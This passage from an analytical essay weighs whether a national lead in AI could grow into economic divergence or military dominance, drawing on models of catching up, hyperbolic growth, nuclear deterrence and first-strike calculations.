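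Sytsma also keeps each rate of catching up constant, however large the gap becomes. A follower that is far behind might close a larger share of the gap each year, because it has more to gain from imitation. Sytsma accepts that this would make divergence less common and stop a lead from growing without limit, though the lead could still become very large. But a follower might also lose the ability to copy as it falls behind, if it could no longer afford the chips or keep its best engineers.

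The model also leaves out third countries and alliances. A real follower could pool its chips with its allies, buy AI from another supplier, or trade with the leader and share in its growth. Britain's rivals caught up in a world with many other buyers and sellers of machinery. These omissions probably make a runaway lead look more likely than it is, although the leader could have allies too.

### Acting after a gap has opened

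Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited to act until the leader had five times its income. One set of policies, "full-stack denial", holds back the leader's research, chip supply and reinvestment in hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each. The delay is the average for the runs in which the leader reached a 100-fold gap anyway.

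| Policy | Gaps averted with self-improvement | Delay | Gaps averted without self-improvement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5 percent | 1.3 years | 92.8 percent | 6.9 years |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8 percent | 0.1 years | 19.3 percent | 1.3 years |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on reinvestment because it weakens several steps of the reinvestment loop at once. It does little against self-improvement, since most of the leader's growth then comes from the technology itself. Acting earlier helps in both cases. When the follower began strong denial soon after a gap appeared, it prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps that involved self-improvement.

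The contrast is partly a result of how the test was set up. The strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while Sytsma's self-improving runs have values of up to 0.50, so in most of them λx stays positive and the lead keeps growing. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would look far more effective, but nobody knows what policy could do that. The 92.8 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

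It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could cut off the rival's chip supply. China's limits on rare earth exports show that a follower can sometimes control something the leader needs, but a leader with several years' warning could look for other sources.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers a simpler way for a lead to grow. Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that after AGI, growth could instead speed up as an economy gets larger, if machines could do physical as well as mental work. The economy could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth very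 much.

If an economy starts with output Y₀, and k sets the strength of the feedback, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

In hyperbolic growth, an economy's growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times its current output, so the larger of two economies with the same k always grows faster. If k is 0.001 and the two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, the larger grows by 6 percent a year at first and the smaller by 4 percent.

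| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |

By year 15 the larger economy is growing at a rate of 60 percent a year and the smaller one at 10 percent. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy shortly before year 17, so it can only describe growth until some physical constraint limits it.

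The smaller economy reaches 60 after 8.3 years and stays 8.3 years behind the larger one at every later level. The ratio between them rises rapidly because each year of delay comes to represent more and more growth. To stop the ratio from growing, the smaller economy would have to keep shortening its delay, and copying is the obvious way to do that.

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. If they trade freely, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to produce more than half of world output to win by cutting itself off. The United States and its allies together already produce that much.

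Davidson thinks AI could also take the United States past half of world output by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison is weak because a small share is much easier to multiply, and Britain's must have started below one-eighth to rise eightfold, while the American share is already a quarter. To reach 70 percent, American output would have to grow from a third of everyone else's combined output to more than double it.

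No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden end to trade would force the leader to rebuild whole industries, such as ASML's. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its former level everywhere, but a country that had more than half of world output before the break could still have more than half after it. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If economies were doubling every year, even a large loss would not last long.

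He takes the objection about copying more seriously. The leader has to discover each new technology, while rivals can buy it, take it apart or train their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. If American companies develop AGI, they would earn the most by selling its services abroad, where most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in German factories. Germany would then have the robots, the factories and the experienced workers, and those robots could help build the next generation. Competition between American AI companies would make it hard for any of them to refuse such business.

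A follower might still copy too slowly. If AI in the leading country did a year's engineering in a few days, human engineers elsewhere who needed months to understand a product would always be studying something obsolete. But the follower would probably have AI too, a few months behind the leader's, and could use it for copying. Whether it could keep up would depend on how much worse its AI was than the leader's, and during very rapid progress, a lag of a few months might make it far worse.

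Davidson also asks whether countries would join a bloc formed to outgrow everyone else. If 51 members of a group of 100 equals could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Potential members might foresee this and refuse to join. He replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

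Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. Its government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, accepting lower output for a time in exchange for a larger share later. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He thinks it more likely that a group of allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the economy.

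A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he expects that soon after AGI, such capital would take about a year to double. At that rate the company would need nine years, and by then others would surely have comparable AI. He considers it unlikely but possible that a company would overtake the rest of the world, since AI much more capable than the first AGI might build things faster.

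A lead that copying would eventually erode could also become permanent if the leader used it to take something that others could not take later. For example, less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was far ahead when it became possible to collect the rest might claim most of it. Its rivals could then copy all its methods without catching up, because its advantage would have changed from informational to physical. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources.

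Some companies already want governments to do more to prevent copying. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped Chinese developers from evading chip controls and distilling American models. This is a much more modest goal than outgrowing the world, but still a hard one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year on both sides, a 12-month lead requires the leader to have 10 times as much as the follower, and a 24-month lead requires 100 times as much. The American advantage in chips is about 7 to 1. Better secrecy could make up some of the difference. But if growth accelerated to thirtyfold a year, a 24-month lead would require 900 times as much effective compute.

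The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and describes the administration's aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports would bring American companies income to reinvest in chips, which could strengthen Sytsma's hardware loop. But they would also give other countries the products and experience that Davidson thinks a leader would have to withhold.

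## Could an AI lead be turned into power over other states?

A lead in AI gives a state power over others only if it makes them less able to refuse its demands. In 1945 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and Stalin still refused to loosen his hold on Eastern Europe. A state leading in AI would face a harder task, because its main rivals have their own nuclear weapons. Each relies on its second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. As long as a country keeps that ability, even a far richer opponent cannot safely threaten its survival.

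### The case for military dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would bring "complete dominance" over countries without it. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on weapons day and night, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce huge numbers of drones and missile interceptors.

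Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

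Turning an AI lead into power over other states would require very fast research. If the leader's AI makes its military research m times as fast as its rival's, and the rival gets equally good AI T years later, the leader gains (m − 1) × T years of military technology over its rival in the meantime. The table shows how large m must be.

| Lead in AI | For a 20-year military lead | For a 30-year military lead |
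|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 year | 21-fold | 31-fold |
| 8 months | 31-fold | 46-fold |
| 3 months | 81-fold | 121-fold |

Evaluators in 2026 mostly found American leads of three to eight months, and the best estimate was that AI sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That speed-up was in software, which doesn't require building and testing physical weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that during an intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. His military argument therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, which nobody has yet observed.

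The Gulf War is also a poor guide to a conflict between great powers, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Even against Iraq, victory was limited, as Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after the coalition drove his army out of Kuwait.

Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrents too, by finding hidden weapons and intercepting any that survived an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several others who share this worry, including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang.

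*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more modest argument that does not depend on superintelligence. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large AI lead could then afford systems that have always been too expensive to build at the necessary scale.

### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

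*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. If π is the chance that the strike removes the rival's ability to retaliate, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it, then the attacker needs a prize worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

The table uses invented values of 1,000 for D and 10 for I.

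| Chance that the strike succeeds | Smallest prize worth the risk |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1,020 |
| 90 percent | 122 |
| 99 percent | 20 |

If a strike had even odds of success, the prize would have to be worth more than the damage of a nuclear war to justify it. At 99 percent, a prize worth a small fraction of that damage would be enough. AI could therefore weaken deterrence a great deal by making an attacker more confident, even if a failed strike remained just as disastrous. But nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent, so a leader would have to trust an estimate of the odds from simulations.

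According to Pimpale, the attacker would have to stop the rival from launching its missiles on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its missile silos, and intercept whatever survives, all at the same time. The attacker's leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks expense rather than physics has prevented this so far.

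Even a small failure would ruin the plan. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads and a strike destroys 98 percent of them, leaving ten. In the longer essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, and the chances were independent, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping any given warhead but only a 66 percent chance of stopping all ten. The attacker would run a one-in-three risk of losing at least one city. Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles that Iran launched in 2024. By that count about three got through, and a country can bear that only if the missiles carry ordinary explosives.

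Better defences would need many more interceptors, so the argument depends on their price. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and another missile costs the rival $1 million, so the rival can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. But the tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts in the shorter article would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the defender would probably need several interceptors for each missile.

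Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to derive from Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach a tenfold saving, the companies would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that component prices mostly cover engineering and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is plausible for devices made in small numbers, but large-scale production would already have spread those costs over many units without AI.

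### Submarines, decoys and other countermeasures

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, because they can be almost anywhere in the ocean. Russia and three members of NATO treat them as central to their deterrents, according to Pruet and colleagues. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint traces from background noise. AI might also help discover materials for more sensitive detectors, though Pruet and colleagues note that no one has confirmed a breakthrough.

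The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples of such countermeasures. Russian and Ukrainian forces both use many decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. In future, underwater drones could imitate missile submarines, and AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite data.

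The side that hides has an advantage because it needs only a few survivors, while the searcher has to find nearly everything. If the searcher had a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all of them would be 77 percent for a group of five and 60 percent for a group of ten. Pimpale accepts that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks an attacker with better AI would adapt faster. The attacker may adapt its designs faster, but a decoy is still usually cheaper than the sensors needed to expose it, and a lagging country that can afford several kinds of hiding place does not need the best AI.

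The United States may have come close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. In the longer essay, Pimpale describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The American navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Yet this did not make the Soviet Union give in to American demands, and no American president could be sure that the strike would work.

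That history also points to a problem with using such a capability as a threat. A country that prepares a disarming strike in secret gives its rival no time for countermeasures, but it gains no bargaining power until it reveals what it can do. If it prepares openly, the rival might give in without a fight, as Pimpale suggests, or might spend the years of preparation hiding more weapons.

### Building the hardware and learning to use it

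Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to turn it into a disarming capability. A rival three to eight months behind would have matched the leader's original model long before the leader finished building that capability. The leader's AI would also have improved, so the rival would still be one or two generations of models behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a gap would be enough. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not one whose AI was slightly worse. They add that robotics has progressed more slowly than software, which limits how quickly even excellent designs could become weapons.

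Slow construction can also hurt the defender. According to Generous and colleagues, the United States began building its first *Columbia*-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. They are not sure that any change to existing forces would protect those forces against weaknesses that AI discovered. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea detection ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last of the twelve planned submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol.

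The example shows that a fleet meant to serve until late in the century could be badly suited to a period of rapid discovery. But a country would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, so the example does not show that anyone would have a working detection network by 2040. Pimpale concedes that the need for experiments would at some point limit military research, however capable the AI became. Scientists also disagree about the speed of discovery. Pruet and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science by improving the predictions of wrong theories enough that researchers keep using them.

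Armed forces then have to learn to use what they buy. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. One thought officials had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. OpenAI, which published the interviews, sells AI to governments, so it gains if they adopt it faster. But the interviewees had run large military organisations, and their view of adoption matches what Jeffrey Ding found about the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies.

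The best AI may not even be what matters most in battle. Burdette and other RAND researchers (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend that American forces use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, independent decisions by junior commanders, and resilience against hacking. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, a central finding was that a large swarm of cheap drones beats a smaller number of better ones. The researchers used a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is

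strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)².

By this rule, 1,000 simple drones are a match for 250 drones that are each sixteen times as effective. The rule assumes that every drone can attack any opponent, which is seldom quite true. If it is roughly right, a country with slightly worse AI and many more factories could fight the AI leader on roughly equal terms. The leader could also have the larger swarm, but only if it had used its lead to expand production.

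### Why a sudden advantage invites attack

A country that is falling behind in AI could attack the leader before the lead becomes decisive. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. In one, AI improves gradually as a country puts more resources into it, and the weaker side would lose more by attacking than by accepting its position. In the other, AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, so the weaker side may prefer the damage of a war to the consequences of doing nothing.

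A simple calculation shows the difference. Let s be the chance that an attack or sabotage would stop the leader, q the chance that the leader would otherwise come to dominate, L the loss from domination, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack pays only if

s × q × L > C.

If L is 100, C is 20 and s is one half, the weaker side should attack once it thinks domination is more than 40 percent likely. If the leader's gains are gradual and L is only 10, attacking is never worthwhile with C at 20.

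Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning against an American race to superintelligence. They argue that only a sudden leap could give a country a decisive military advantage, because rivals would copy or match a gradual one, or would see it coming and interfere. But rivals would also have the most reason to prevent a sudden leap. America could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not tell how close America was, or thought they could win the race themselves. Better security could stop foreign spies from stealing the research and ending the lead, but it would also give their governments a stronger reason to attack.

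A gradual advantage gives other states time to form alliances, negotiate and do their own research. It still carries some risk, since Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's growing power has led states to start preventive wars.

Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that a state would attack over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, which would keep their estimate of q low. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, which would keep s low. Both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons, which makes C enormous. It is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion might seem just as threatening. Taiwan adds to the danger because it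 produces so many of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", no major power would try to seize a monopoly on superintelligence because its rivals could disable its AI projects (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not believable, because neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to strike. This criticism is strongest against a threat to destroy a whole industry. Quietly sabotaging a single training run would be much easier, but it would delay the rival for much less time.

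Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends partly on how much they would gain by winning. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scoring, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries are likely to race if the advantage of being first outweighs the added risks, even though both might do better by slowing down together. The two analyses differ mainly in their assumptions about how dangerous victory would be. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a country can only choose how fast to develop AGI, so the loser cannot attack.

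### Would anyone notice the breakthrough?

A country cannot respond to an advantage that it does not know about. In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Modern War Institute recounts that even then, some senior American officials did not want to believe that the US nuclear monopoly had ended, and analysts had to show them more evidence. An AI system that crosses an important threshold releases no particles that other countries could detect in this way.

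Pruet and colleagues suggest that scientists might one day make militarily important discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. Something close to this has already happened. Most of the world did not know about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found until the companies announced them.

Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, because foreign governments could watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and staff. They are probably right that governments could detect the project and estimate its size. It would be much harder to tell whether the project had succeeded, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or run automated research, and two data centres that look identical from a satellite can hold models of very different ability.

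This uncertainty could make war either more or less likely. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that a government may hesitate to strike first if it cannot trust its information about an enemy's forces. Rendall and colleagues worry that two countries might each think AI gives them the advantage, and both expect to win. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so developing it faster could make the world more stable. Her argument works only if countries can tell when that period is over. The Modern War Institute's article predicts that they will recognise superintelligence slowly and disagree about it. If so, the ambiguity would continue after the technology existed.

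Countries may also act on fears that turn out to be wrong. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrent to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching at the first warning. Some might automate retaliation. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to allow a nuclear response even if an attack cut off the country's leaders, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures make it harder for a country leading in AI to threaten these countries, but also make accidental war more likely.

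### Wealth and the ability to compel

A large economic lead does not always turn into a military one, though supporters of an AI race often assume it would. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but decades of sanctions and threats have not made it give up its nuclear weapons. If AI made the United States a hundred times richer than China, China's submarines and missiles would still deter an attack until the United States could find and stop nearly all of them. A leader that rich could afford far more sensors and interceptors, but its rival would see it building them.

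Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AI leader could threaten them more easily than it could threaten nuclear-armed states, as powerful states already do. It could also apply economic pressure, because cutting off a country's access to AI would harm it if its companies and public offices depended on the leader's models. The brief American restrictions on foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that such a cut-off is possible. But as long as good open-weight models are only a few months behind, the country could switch to one of them if it had enough chips. The leader would have more leverage if that gap widened or if it also controlled the supply of chips.

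A threat works only if the target expects to be better off by giving in. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why a country with overwhelming AI would struggle to offer that assurance. Its good behaviour while rivals could still resist would be weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Its leaders could change, or could become more ambitious as domination came within reach. A rival that expected to lose its independence whatever it conceded would have little reason to concede anything. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be easier in practice, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that domination is possible or that the leading country wants it.
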